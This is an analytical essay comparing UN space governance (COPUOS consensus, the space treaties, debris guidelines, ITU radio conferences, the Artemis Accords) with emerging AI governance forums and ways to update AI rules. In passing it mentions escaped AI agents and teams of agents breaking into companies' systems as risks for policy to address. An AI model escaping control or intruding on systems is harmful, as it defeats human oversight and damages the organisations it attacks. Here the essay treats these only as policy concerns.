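On 19 March 1962 COPUOS's chairman, Matsch of Austria, announced after private consultations that members would aim to reach agreement "without need for voting", according to the committee's *Verbatim Record of the Second Meeting* (1962). He asked for objections, heard none, and declared the matter decided. In COPUOS's *Verbatim Record of the Third Meeting* (1962), the Soviet delegate, Morozov, welcomed the end of a long period in which others had tried to organise the work on "unacceptable" premises. COPUOS's Legal Subcommittee followed the same practice.

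The understanding stated an aim but did not abolish voting, and in 1982 states voted on a dispute over satellite television. Socialist and developing countries wanted companies to get a government's agreement before broadcasting into its country, and Western governments refused. After about ten years of talks in COPUOS, the General Assembly adopted the rule as a set of principles by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. The principles did not bind the opponents, which included the United States, Japan, Britain and West Germany, which had much of the technology.

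Consensus gave small countries a veto but little part in the drafting. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on texts in private and then consulted their allies. Other members often saw a draft only when it reached the meeting. In July 1966 India's delegate, Krishna Rao, wrote a complete alternative to the Outer Space Treaty, but a Lebanese colleague persuaded him not to submit it because it might disrupt the superpowers' talks. Chad, a member since 1961, sent nobody to the 1966 sessions.

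### A meeting in June 2026

In practice, consensus means that nobody in the room objects. The United Nations' *Outer Space* (2026), an automatic transcript of a COPUOS meeting on 18 June, shows how slow this can be. The chair took the Committee through its report paragraph by paragraph. The American delegate objected to the verb "noted" in a paragraph that everyone supported, because noting something is a mild form of action and so did not belong in a summary. After some discussion, the Committee moved that paragraph and the next to the section for decisions and changed the verb to "reaffirmed". Ukraine then proposed a sentence about the UN affiliation of a training centre hosted by a Russian space academy. Russia objected, and the chair left the sentence pending.

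The meeting had to end by seven o'clock because the UN was short of money. According to Martinez, the Committee failed to adopt its report, which left it without an agreed agenda or timetable for 2027. Italy was to seek agreement on both at the General Assembly in October.

Time was already tight. The UN had cut the session from eight days to seven and limited most statements to three minutes. With two three-hour meetings a day, seven days provide 42 hours. Eighty-four countries attended, so if each had spoken for three minutes on ten items, they would have needed

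84 × 3 × 10 ÷ 60 = 42 hours

The agenda had 18 items, so much of the negotiation moved to informal talks in English. Some translated documents arrived only on the last afternoon, which left delegates who relied on them a few hours to decide whether to object.

Members who do not attend a session cannot object during it. The National Space Society's *Key Themes from the 68th Session of COPUOS* (2025) reports that 81 of the 104 members attended the previous year's session. About a quarter of members were absent from each of the two sessions.

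In one of the disputes, in February 2026, the United States rejected the term "developing countries" in favour of "countries in special situations", while China and several others insisted on the old wording. The Scientific and Technical Subcommittee could adopt only a bare procedural report. Jenet, Schuman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Is COPUOS at a turning point?* that delegations broadly agreed on the technical subjects, such as how satellite operators should coordinate their manoeuvres. That agreement is somewhat reassuring about space cooperation, but the episode shows that under a consensus rule, a quarrel about something else can hold up work on which members agree.

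### Why the treaties stopped

The Committee produced all five space treaties while it had fewer than half its present members.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Members when the General Assembly adopted the text |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | 28 |
| Rescue Agreement | 1968 | 28 |
| Liability Convention | 1972 | 28 |
| Registration Convention | 1975 | 37 |
| Moon Agreement | 1979 | 47 |

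Martinez argues that growth has made the Committee more legitimate but also slower, and that texts have to be "watered down" before everyone will accept them. A simple model supports him. If each member independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all would accept it would be

28 members: 0.99²⁸ ≈ 75 percent

110 members: 0.99¹¹⁰ ≈ 33 percent

Members don't decide independently, though. They negotiate in groups, and a small country will rarely block a text alone if its allies and donors support it. In the 1960s, a draft's fate depended on decisions in Washington and Moscow. The timing also doesn't fit the idea that the number of members is the main reason new treaties stopped. COPUOS had 53 members in 1980 and only 70 in 2010, after three decades without a new treaty.

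The superpowers' loss of interest fits the timing better. The Moon Agreement was the first space treaty that both of them declined to join. American critics then began to attack COPUOS itself. The Heritage Foundation's *How the U.N. Is Off Course in Outer Space* argues that Washington should stop devoting "energies and resources" to UN bodies that betray their responsibilities. The space powers could still write treaties when they wanted something from one another. In 1998 fifteen governments, including those of the United States and Russia, signed a binding agreement on the International Space Station, which they had negotiated outside COPUOS.

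States may have stopped making space treaties because they had enough law already, though this applies mainly to the space powers, which had secured free access to orbit and a ban on territorial claims by 1967. Vague wording also suits a country that wants to mine the Moon, since it can pass its own law and call that an interpretation of existing law. Sandler finds wide agreement, including in the United States, that satellite operators need clearer rules, but no workable way to turn that agreement into a treaty. Lost interest probably explains why the treaties stopped, and the number of members makes new ones harder to agree on.

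COPUOS did continue to produce soft law. UNOOSA's briefing for new delegates calls its operational guidelines "the treaties of our times".

### Nine years for 21 voluntary guidelines

Even a non-binding text can take years of work, as the guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities show. COPUOS set up a working group in 2010, which Martinez chaired for most of its existence. By 2016 it had agreed on twelve guidelines, and by early 2018 on nine more. Under two of them, operators should share contact details and orbital data, and check throughout a flight whether a satellite might hit something.

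The group's mandate ran out in June 2018, before the Committee had adopted the 21 agreed guidelines. Seven other drafts remained in dispute, and Russia, which had proposed several of them, was reluctant to let the 21 go ahead without the disputed ones. SpaceQ's *The final session of the 61st meeting of the United Nations Committee*, which covers that month's session, criticizes the power of any one nation to stop the Committee from making "even unenforceable recommendations". The Committee adopted the 21 guidelines in June 2019. Payload's *COPUOS Update on Sustainable Use of Space* says the work took more than a decade, which is fair if that includes the informal talks before 2010.

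Most of the seven abandoned drafts dealt with subjects close to military matters, such as removing or destroying objects in orbit and tampering with another country's satellite through its software. A guideline on removing debris also covers spacecraft that could seize a working satellite, so delegations treated it as a security issue as well as a safety one.

States have been free to decide whether and how to follow the guidelines they did adopt. Officials at several space agencies told Sandler that they weigh the benefits and drawbacks of following each one. In June 2026 an expert group failed to agree on how to carry out the two guidelines on sharing data and avoiding collisions. The working group that succeeded the original one could not agree on its next work plan either.

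Nine years is a long time in AI. A committee that began work in June 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, would have finished in June 2026, and its recommendations would not have bound developers.

### Weapons in a separate forum

In the late 1950s the Soviet Union wanted to discuss military uses of space together with missiles and American bases abroad, while the United States preferred to deal with space separately. COPUOS took up the peaceful uses and left weapons mostly to the disarmament negotiators, but the most important rule on space weapons, Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, came from its Legal Subcommittee.

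The Conference on Disarmament has produced no such rule. A committee there discussed an arms race in space every year from 1985 to 1994 without a mandate to negotiate. The Conference needs consensus even to adopt its annual programme of work, so a member can block work on one subject until the others agree to take up another. For years China wanted parallel negotiations on space weapons and material for nuclear bombs, while the United States wanted to negotiate only on nuclear material. Pakistan later blocked the talks on nuclear material.

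The last treaty the Conference negotiated was the 1996 ban on nuclear tests, which it could not adopt because India objected. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them, including the United States, China and India, are not parties. As with satellite television, voting allowed the text to be adopted despite objections but could not make the objectors join.

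States that had given up on the Conference turned to temporary UN working groups. In late 2021 the General Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 8, with 9 abstentions, for a group on responsible behaviour in space, according to Payload's *UN Committee Votes “Yes” on Space Norms Resolution*. Russia and China voted against it, and Russia objected that the group should deal with an arms race instead.

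| Group | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on space weapons, 2018–2019 | 25 chosen experts | No report, after an American objection |
| Responsible behaviour in space, 2022–2023 | Any UN member | No report, after Russian objections |
| Experts on space weapons, 2023–2024 | 25 chosen experts | Agreed report, no treaty text |
| Space weapons and behaviour, 2025–2028 | Any UN member | Final report due by 2028 |

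The 2024 expert report was a modest success because the group accepted that binding rules and voluntary norms could complement each other, which had been the main disagreement between Russia and the West. The group's small size may have helped, but the 2019 expert group was just as small and one government still blocked it. The General Assembly then nearly created two rival groups, a British one on behaviour and a Russian one on weapons, but merged the proposals into a single group that runs until 2028.

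Keeping weapons off the agenda of COPUOS let it go on adopting guidelines while the Conference on Disarmament could not agree on what to discuss. American and Russian engineers could talk about collisions without first settling an argument about missile defence. But subjects with both a civilian and a military side, like the seven abandoned guidelines, had no suitable forum. This problem has grown as more satellites have become able to approach and grab others.

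### The Artemis Accords and the debris committee

Governments can avoid the vetoes of a large committee by starting with a group that already agrees. In October 2020, the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of voluntary principles for exploring the Moon. Sandler counted 59 signatories in December 2025, and Portugal and Oman signed in January 2026. Countries that join accept the existing text and gain no veto over it, which largely explains how the Accords could add more than fifty signatories in five years.

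The Accords fill gaps that COPUOS left. For instance, they suggest "safety zones" around lunar equipment, within which others should coordinate before they operate. A country that signs takes on no binding obligations and moves closer to the American lunar programme. But no two operators have yet wanted the same site on the Moon, so nobody knows whether the zones would prevent a dispute.

Russia and China, the two powers most likely to dispute a landing site with the United States, have not signed the Artemis Accords, the American-led rules that would cover such a dispute. In 2021 they announced a rival project, the International Lunar Research Station, which they hope to have in basic form by about 2035. By 2025 China said that 17 countries and international organisations had joined. Thailand and Senegal belong to both groups.

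The Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, by contrast, consists of 13 space agencies. NASA and the European, Japanese and Russian agencies founded it in 1993, and its members now include the agencies of China, India and Ukraine. Like COPUOS, it works by consensus, yet it agreed on debris guidelines in 2002, and COPUOS adopted a shorter version five years later.

The debris committee had several advantages over COPUOS. Its members were engineers with a common problem, they represented most of the world's launches, and their guidelines did not bind any government. Political support for a text was easier to find once the agencies expected to follow it had agreed that they could. This would be harder to reproduce in AI, where the most knowledgeable engineers work for competing companies.

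### AI forums in late 2026

AI already has a universal forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every UN member. It limited both to the non-military domain. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Under COPUOS's consensus rule, the American objection alone would have stopped the appointments. But a majority vote cannot make American companies or agencies show the panel anything confidential.

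Al Jazeera reported on 23 November that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. COPUOS spent nine years on voluntary guidelines, so a year seems very optimistic for anything detailed. A short statement of principles is more plausible, especially if the General Assembly can adopt it by vote. But negotiators often prefer to avoid votes, and Boeree (2023), in *Consensus in COPUOS*, notes that international bodies increasingly choose consensus.

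Two weeks before Guterres spoke, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Like the Artemis Accords, the Paris Call is open to anyone who accepts its text. Unlike the Accords, which the United States led, it has the support of neither leading AI power.

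| Forum | Members | How it decides | Military AI | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The experts agree on reports | Excluded | Not members |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states | Discussion, with no binding decisions | Excluded | Can take part in discussions |
| Paris Call | Six countries, ten companies | Each signer chooses to join | Not among its main promises | Sign directly |
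| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Members agree on joint work | Not its main task | Work with the institutes |
| US–China talks | Two governments | Both must agree | Included | Not members |

The United States, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Kenya and the EU founded the network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The institutes test models and compare methods, which makes the network the nearest AI equivalent of the debris committee. However, China, which publishes the best open-weight models, is not a member.

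Only the bilateral talks between Washington and Beijing have touched on the most sensitive military question, human control of nuclear weapons. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 without issuing a joint statement, and the two presidents issued a statement on the question that November. Two governments can talk quickly and in private, but other countries cannot take part or find out what the two discussed.

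States otherwise address military AI mostly in separate forums, much as they do space weapons. They have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, in a forum that also works by consensus. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

Separating civilian from military AI may help the UN panel in the short run, since armies have no reason to obstruct a study of AI in hospitals. The separation will be hard to maintain for frontier models. A panel could study a commercial model that finds software flaws, but it couldn't study how an army uses the same model. The equivalent problem in space affected only a few kinds of satellite, whereas in AI it affects the main product, general-purpose models. An AI body could reduce the problem by covering any risk that these models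 create, whoever uses them, and leaving only complete weapons to the disarmament forums.

### A universal body, a club, or a club first

A universal body has a better claim than a smaller group to make rules for everyone. Most countries will use frontier AI and many could suffer from its misuse, but few help build it, and many don't belong to the smaller groups that discuss rules for it. Rules made by a universal body are also more likely to last, because governments that helped make them have less excuse to call them foreign interference.

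Universal bodies are slow, and much of the delay comes from their decision rule. COPUOS could have continued its technical work more easily in 2026 if a majority had been able to approve an agenda and a factual report. An AI body could allow votes on such matters and require consent only for new duties. The risk is that a majority that controls the agenda can use it against a leading power, which may then walk out, as the Soviet Union did in 1959. The risk is smaller if votes can only continue existing work and cannot add new subjects. COPUOS itself is unlikely to adopt majority voting. Martinez reports that its members remain determined to keep consensus and are instead considering shorter reports, merged agenda items and more work between sessions.

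A club can move faster than a UN body and ask more of its members. A club for frontier AI would need only the United States, China and the few other places that supply the chips. One of those places is Taiwan, which has no seat at the UN, and Beijing would oppose giving it one. A club could more easily find a way to include Taiwan, as the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC did by calling its members "economies" and admitting Taiwan as "Chinese Taipei" alongside China.

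But a club can restrain a race only if it includes those who need restraining. The debris committee included them, but the Artemis Accords do not, and the Paris Call and the network of institutes are more like the Accords. They can develop tests and information-sharing practices that a later agreement could adopt, but six countries and ten companies cannot slow a race if the other competitors have made no commitments.

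In space governance, the most successful approach has been to agree on a text in a small group and then take it to a universal body. This produced both the Outer Space Treaty and the debris guidelines. For AI, the same approach would start with the United States and China, perhaps with an agreement on a narrow subject such as alerts about escaped AI agents. Their technical institutes could turn the agreement into common tests, and the General Assembly could then invite other countries to join.

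This order worked in the 1960s partly because the texts required little of other countries. Chad, which had no means of putting nuclear weapons in orbit, gave up nothing by promising not to do so. An AI agreement that left frontier models with two countries and restricted chips for the rest would put the others at a disadvantage, giving them more reason to refuse it. The two powers would probably need to offer access to models or compute, and let other countries negotiate the terms of that access before the draft was final.

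## Keeping rules current as the technology changes

An AI agreement could be out of date before most states join it. Space law has three ways to update a rule. The parties can amend a treaty, national regulators can turn voluntary guidelines into licence conditions, and the ITU's members can revise the Radio Regulations at regular conferences.

### Amending the Outer Space Treaty

Article XV of the Outer Space Treaty lets any party propose an amendment. The amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties (60 of 118) accept it, but only for those that do.

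The parties have never amended the Outer Space Treaty. The Space Review cites the difficulty of reaching a majority as one reason, but it is probably not the main one. Sixty countries without rockets could pass an amendment, and the United States, Russia and China could continue under the old text. An amendment that restricts the space powers is useful only if they accept it, which in the United States would require approval by two-thirds of the Senate.

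Sandler lists several suggestions from scholars, including a method for allocating parts of celestial bodies (1996) and new rules on crowded orbits (2022), but none won serious support. Governments want different things from a new text, such as arms control, a share of mining profits or safety zones, so negotiations over one article tend to expand to all the others.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, from which the space negotiators borrowed, has expanded much more than the Outer Space Treaty. Its parties have met regularly since 1961 and have added agreements on seals and marine life and, in 1991, a ban on mining. The Outer Space Treaty provides for no such meetings. A single scheduled review would probably not have kept it current. The Liability and Registration Conventions both called for the General Assembly to consider revising them after ten years, but neither text has changed.

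### From 25 years to five

In 2002 the space agencies' debris committee recommended that satellites in low orbit come down within 25 years of the end of their mission. The UN's 2007 version left out the number and asked operators only to limit how long dead satellites stay in low orbit. Some national regulators, including France's in 2011, made the 25-year limit binding.

A limit of this kind weakens as traffic grows, even if every operator obeys it. Once the numbers settle down,

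dead satellites in orbit = satellites retired per year × years each one stays

If operators retire 100 satellites a year and each stays in orbit for the full 25-year limit, there will be 2,500 dead satellites in orbit. At 1,000 a year, there will be 25,000. Cutting the limit to five years would reduce that to 5,000, still twice the original number.

In 2022 the FCC decided that it was "no longer sustainable" to leave satellites in low orbit for decades. The commissioners voted 4–0 on 29 September for a five-year limit and gave the industry two years to adapt, according to Defense Daily. The limit covers satellites that end their mission in or pass through the region below 2,000 kilometres and will fall back without control (Federal Register, 2024). It also applies to foreign companies that want to serve American customers, even though their governments never agreed to it.

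A different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), regulates the rockets that carry these satellites. In 2023 it proposed a 25-year limit for the upper stages of commercial rockets, noting that many launches would already comply. The FAA's *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages* (2026) withdrew the proposal in January. Of the 40 comments the agency had received, six concerned costs and seven questioned its authority. An American company therefore has five years to remove a satellite but faces no comparable FAA deadline for the rocket stage that carried it.

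National regulators can move quickly when their authority is clear. The FCC proposed a new rulebook for satellites in October 2025 and adopted it in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026). In a statement on the order, one commissioner said that regulators usually take "years and decades" over such reforms. A later commission could reverse the new rules just as quickly.

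The debris committee revised the international guidelines in 2025 but kept the 25-year maximum, although the European Space Agency (ESA) had adopted a five-year limit for its own projects in 2023. That year ESA also set a limit of one in a thousand on the chance that a dead satellite hits anything larger than a centimetre. Slides from ESA show that by January 2026 only 57 percent of the missions it contributes to were closely aligned with its new approach, no doubt partly because engineers had designed many of them earlier.

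### How many satellites comply

ESA has measured compliance every year since 2017. It uses tracking data, rather than asking the owners, to work out when a satellite stopped manoeuvring, then calculates how long the satellite will stay in orbit. High solar activity shortens that time by expanding the atmosphere and increasing drag, so ESA repeats many of the calculations for different points in the eleven-year solar cycle.

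The table is based on ESA (2026) and covers satellites in low orbit that ended their missions since 2020.

| Mass of satellite | Met the 25-year limit | Would have met it without any action | Met a 5-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99% | 99% | 92% |
| 10 to 100 kg | 88% | 87% | 67% |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 92% | 91% | 88% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 57% | 41% | 40% |

Most of the compliance comes from orbits that clear themselves. In the group from 100 to 1,000 kilograms, 40 percent of satellites needed no action and got none. Operators brought down another 51 percent early, from orbits that already met the limit. That left about 9 percent that had to do something to comply. Counting every controlled re-entry as a success, the share of these that managed it was at most

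(0.7 + 0.3) ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 + 7.1) ≈ 11 percent

ESA's headline success rate for satellites is much higher, at up to 85 percent in the best year of the past decade, but it appears to include satellites that operators brought down early from orbits already within the limit.

The guidelines may still deserve some credit, since a company may choose a low orbit partly to satisfy its regulator. But a low orbit also shortens the delay in an internet connection, and a satellite that fails there soon falls clear of its owner's other satellites. In January 2026 SpaceX said it would lower about 4,400 Starlink satellites from 550 to 480 kilometres for safety, though no rule required it to.

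ESA does not break its figures down by owner, so SpaceX's exact share is unknown, but it must be large. SatNews' *SpaceX Controlled-Deorbit Report Discloses Decommissioning of 260 Starlink Satellites Over Six Months* (2026) implies that SpaceX decommissions about 520 satellites a year. ESA counted 1,200 intact objects of all kinds, including rocket stages, that re-entered in 2025. If SpaceX had chosen a higher orbit, the world's compliance rate would be much lower under the same rules.

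ESA's figure for satellites over a tonne has not improved. It is 57 percent for missions that ended since 2020, and almost the same for those that ended since 2000 and since 2010. Many of these satellites fly high enough to need an engine burn at the end of their lives, so the 25-year limit ought to have had the most effect on this group.

The share of rocket stages that operators steer back into the atmosphere after launch rose from 10 percent to over 65 percent in a decade. ESA (2025) reports that about 90 percent of stages in low orbit now meet the 25-year limit and about 80 percent meet a five-year one. Bringing a stage down takes fuel, so operators have clearly changed their behaviour. But the change happened without the FAA rule, and ESA links part of it to launches of large constellations, which again suggests that SpaceX played a role.

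The geostationary orbit offers a cleaner test, because there is no air to clear it. Operators have to push a dead satellite higher, by at least

235 + 1,000 × C × (A ÷ m) kilometres

where A is the satellite's area in square metres, m its mass in kilograms, and C a measure of how strongly sunlight pushes on it. With C at 1.5 and 0.04 square metres per kilogram, the answer is 295 kilometres, close to the 300 that Dish promised the FCC. The move uses roughly three months' worth of the fuel that keeps a satellite in position. Even so, between 70 and 90 percent of satellites retired in most years of the past decade made it. This is the best evidence that the debris guidelines changed behaviour, although operators also have a selfish reason to comply, since they often want the old satellite's position for its replacement.

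None of this is enough to stop debris from accumulating. ESA projects that if present behaviour continues, the risk in low orbit will reach four times the level it considers an acceptable first target. About 65 percent of the present risk comes from spent rocket stages, many of them decades old, which stricter rules for new launches cannot bring down.

### Radio rules on a timetable

The ITU holds its radio conferences every three or four years. Each lasts about four weeks and sets the agenda for the next. In between, engineers from governments and companies study each item, and regional groups of countries agree on common positions. Revised rules usually take effect about a year after the conference. If a government has not said whether it accepts them within three years of that date, the ITU treats it as having agreed. Under Article XV of the Outer Space Treaty, by contrast, an amendment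 does not bind a government that stays silent.

The disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 in March 2014, with 239 people aboard, led to a change in the Radio Regulations. Airliners broadcast their position at 1,090 megahertz to receivers on the ground, but there are no such receivers in mid-ocean. Satellites could pick up the broadcasts, but the regulations gave them no protected right to use the frequency for this. That autumn the ITU's members put the subject on the agenda of their next conference, which allocated the frequency to satellite reception in November 2015.

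The process took only 20 months because a conference was already due and nobody had to give anything up. The aircraft were already transmitting, and the satellites only had to receive their signals. The rule would probably not have helped find MH370, whose transponder had stopped working, but it has let controllers follow other aircraft across the oceans.

Revision is much slower when someone stands to lose. The ITU's power limits protect geostationary satellites from interference by constellations in lower orbits. A conference adopted provisional limits in 1997 with a planned French constellation, SkyBridge, in mind, and the conference of 2000 made them final. SkyBridge never flew, but the limits still apply. SpaceX and Amazon consider them far too strict for modern satellites, while geostationary operators defend them. In 2023 the conference agreed to more studies but ruled out any change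 to the limits in 2027 as a result. If members keep to that, the limits will be at least thirty years old before anyone revises them.

### Sandler's conference of the parties

Sandler wants to give the Outer Space Treaty regular meetings of its own. Many environmental treaties have a conference of the parties, where members review the treaty and agree on what its terms mean. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, courts interpreting a treaty must take account of such later agreements between the parties. In 2025 the International Court of Justice indicated that decisions of the climate conference can count as such agreements.

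A space conference could, for example, define the "due regard" that states owe one another under Article IX and decide that it includes removing dead satellites. It could also specify what "continuing supervision" of companies involves, or set the standard of care that was missing after the 2009 collision. Sandler suggests starting with such subjects because governments already agree on much of the substance.

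Sandler's draft article bars the conference from adding to the parties' rights and obligations, even though the proposal is meant to turn voluntary guidelines into binding law. A government that dislikes a five-year disposal limit could therefore argue that the limit is a new obligation and not an interpretation of an old one.

He acknowledges other obstacles. The most direct way to create the conference is to amend the treaty under Article XV, and because the conference would work by consensus, every party would have to accept the amendment. States with no space programme would then have a veto, which they could use over unrelated disputes. Such conferences can also exclude companies and the public, and great powers might stay away.

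States could avoid amending the treaty by agreeing to treat COPUOS decisions as interpretations of it. But COPUOS and the treaty have different members, and COPUOS would still have to decide by consensus. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Updating Cold War-era Outer Space Treaty long overdue. But big hurdles loom*, Sandler called the chances of a space conference within a year "vanishingly slim", but he hoped Britain or India might propose something like it.

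His idea of regular meetings looks more promising for a treaty that does not exist yet. Negotiators of an AI agreement could include the meetings from the start, which would require one article instead of 118 ratifications.

### How far AI moves in one conference cycle

Epoch AI combines the results of many AI tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best. At 14 points a year, a four-year conference cycle would bring

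4 × 14 = 56 points

or almost three times the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The same rate gives a rough price for the delay in each of the procedures described above.

| Procedure | Time it took | Rise in the index at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| The FCC's new rulebook, from proposal to adoption | 9 months | About 11 points |
| Satellite tracking of aircraft, from problem to adoption | 20 months | About 23 points |
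| The five-year disposal limit, from adoption to full effect | 2 years | 28 points |
| Debris guidelines, from the space agencies to the UN | 5 years | 70 points |
| Amendment of the Outer Space Treaty | Never done | – |

Index points don't measure danger, and the trend could change. Some measures have moved faster. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how efficiently models use computing power when they choose AI research experiments, and found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. A year at that pace would mean a sixteenfold gain. Four years would mean a 65,536-fold gain, but ten months of data cannot support a forecast that long.

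Negotiators on a four-year cycle also have to choose their subjects four years ahead. When the last radio conference closed in December 2023, the leading public model was GPT-4, which mostly answered questions. If an AI conference had then set the agenda for its next meeting in late 2027, it would probably have left out large teams of agents that break into other companies' systems.

### Annexes that experts can revise

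A treaty can keep its basic duties in the main text and put the numbers in an annex that is easier to change. The Montreal Protocol does this. If its parties fail to reach consensus, two-thirds of them can vote to tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list, and the change binds all parties after about six months without ratification. In 1987 they agreed to halve production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. By 1992, as the scientific findings worsened and substitutes appeared, they had decided that rich countries would stop almost all production by 1996.

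An AI treaty could likewise set out a duty to test dangerous models in its main text and list the required tests in an annex. Agreeing on how to vote on changes to the annex would be harder, because the United States and China would be reluctant to let a majority of other countries tighten limits on their companies. The Montreal Protocol requires separate majorities among developed and developing countries, and an AI treaty could require a separate majority among the states with the most compute. That would give the United States and China something close to a veto, but only over the annex, and a government that objected to one point could no longer hold up everything else.

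The EU's AI Act already has a version of this. The European Commission can change the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. A panel of independent scientists can also warn the Commission about a model below the threshold.

Rules that set fixed technical limits need quick revision because companies design products to avoid them. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering China a chip with a slower connection and much the same computing power, and the US government took a year to close the loophole.

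### Thresholds that expire

Another option is to give each number an end date, so that governments have to look at it again. They would first have to decide what the number is for. While the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If both trends held for four years, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to become

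10²⁶ × 4⁴ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁸ to keep covering only the largest runs

10²⁶ ÷ 2⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ to keep covering the same abilities

A threshold meant to spare small developers should therefore rise, while one meant to catch a model that could help build a biological weapon should fall, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

End dates do not guarantee a serious review. In 2004 the US Congress barred the FAA from regulating passenger safety on private spaceflights until 2012, except in response to serious accidents or near misses, so that the industry could gain experience first. Congress has repeatedly extended the ban, most recently to January 2028. Extending a deadline is easy when the companies concerned prefer the existing arrangement.

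The default should therefore favour caution. Developers would gain from every delay in the negotiations if a limit on dangerous models lapsed. A limit that tightened automatically each year unless experts agreed to relax it would give them a reason to present evidence. California's law has a weaker mechanism. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model, but the old definition stays until the legislature acts.

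### Standards that start with developers

Debris rules began with the engineers who would have to follow them, and AI rules have taken a similar route much faster. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required stricter safeguards for AI models with more dangerous abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write similar policies. The EU built on these policies in a code of practice in July 2025, and since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish such a policy and follow it. AI rules took 28 months to go from Anthropic's policy to California's legal requirement, while debris rules took nine years to go from the space agencies' guidelines to France's binding limit.

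Developers can update their own policies as soon as they learn something new, which no treaty body can match, but they can also weaken those policies. California lets a developer change its policy as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company under pressure from a competitor could lower its standard and still obey the law.

A regulator can prevent this by setting a minimum standard and tightening it when necessary, as the FCC did when it cut the deadline for removing satellites from low Earth orbit after their missions end from 25 years to five. It needs staff who understand the technology well enough to notice when a standard has become too weak. The FCC could see the warning signs in public launch figures and debris counts. An AI regulator would need test results and incident reports, many of which only the developers have.
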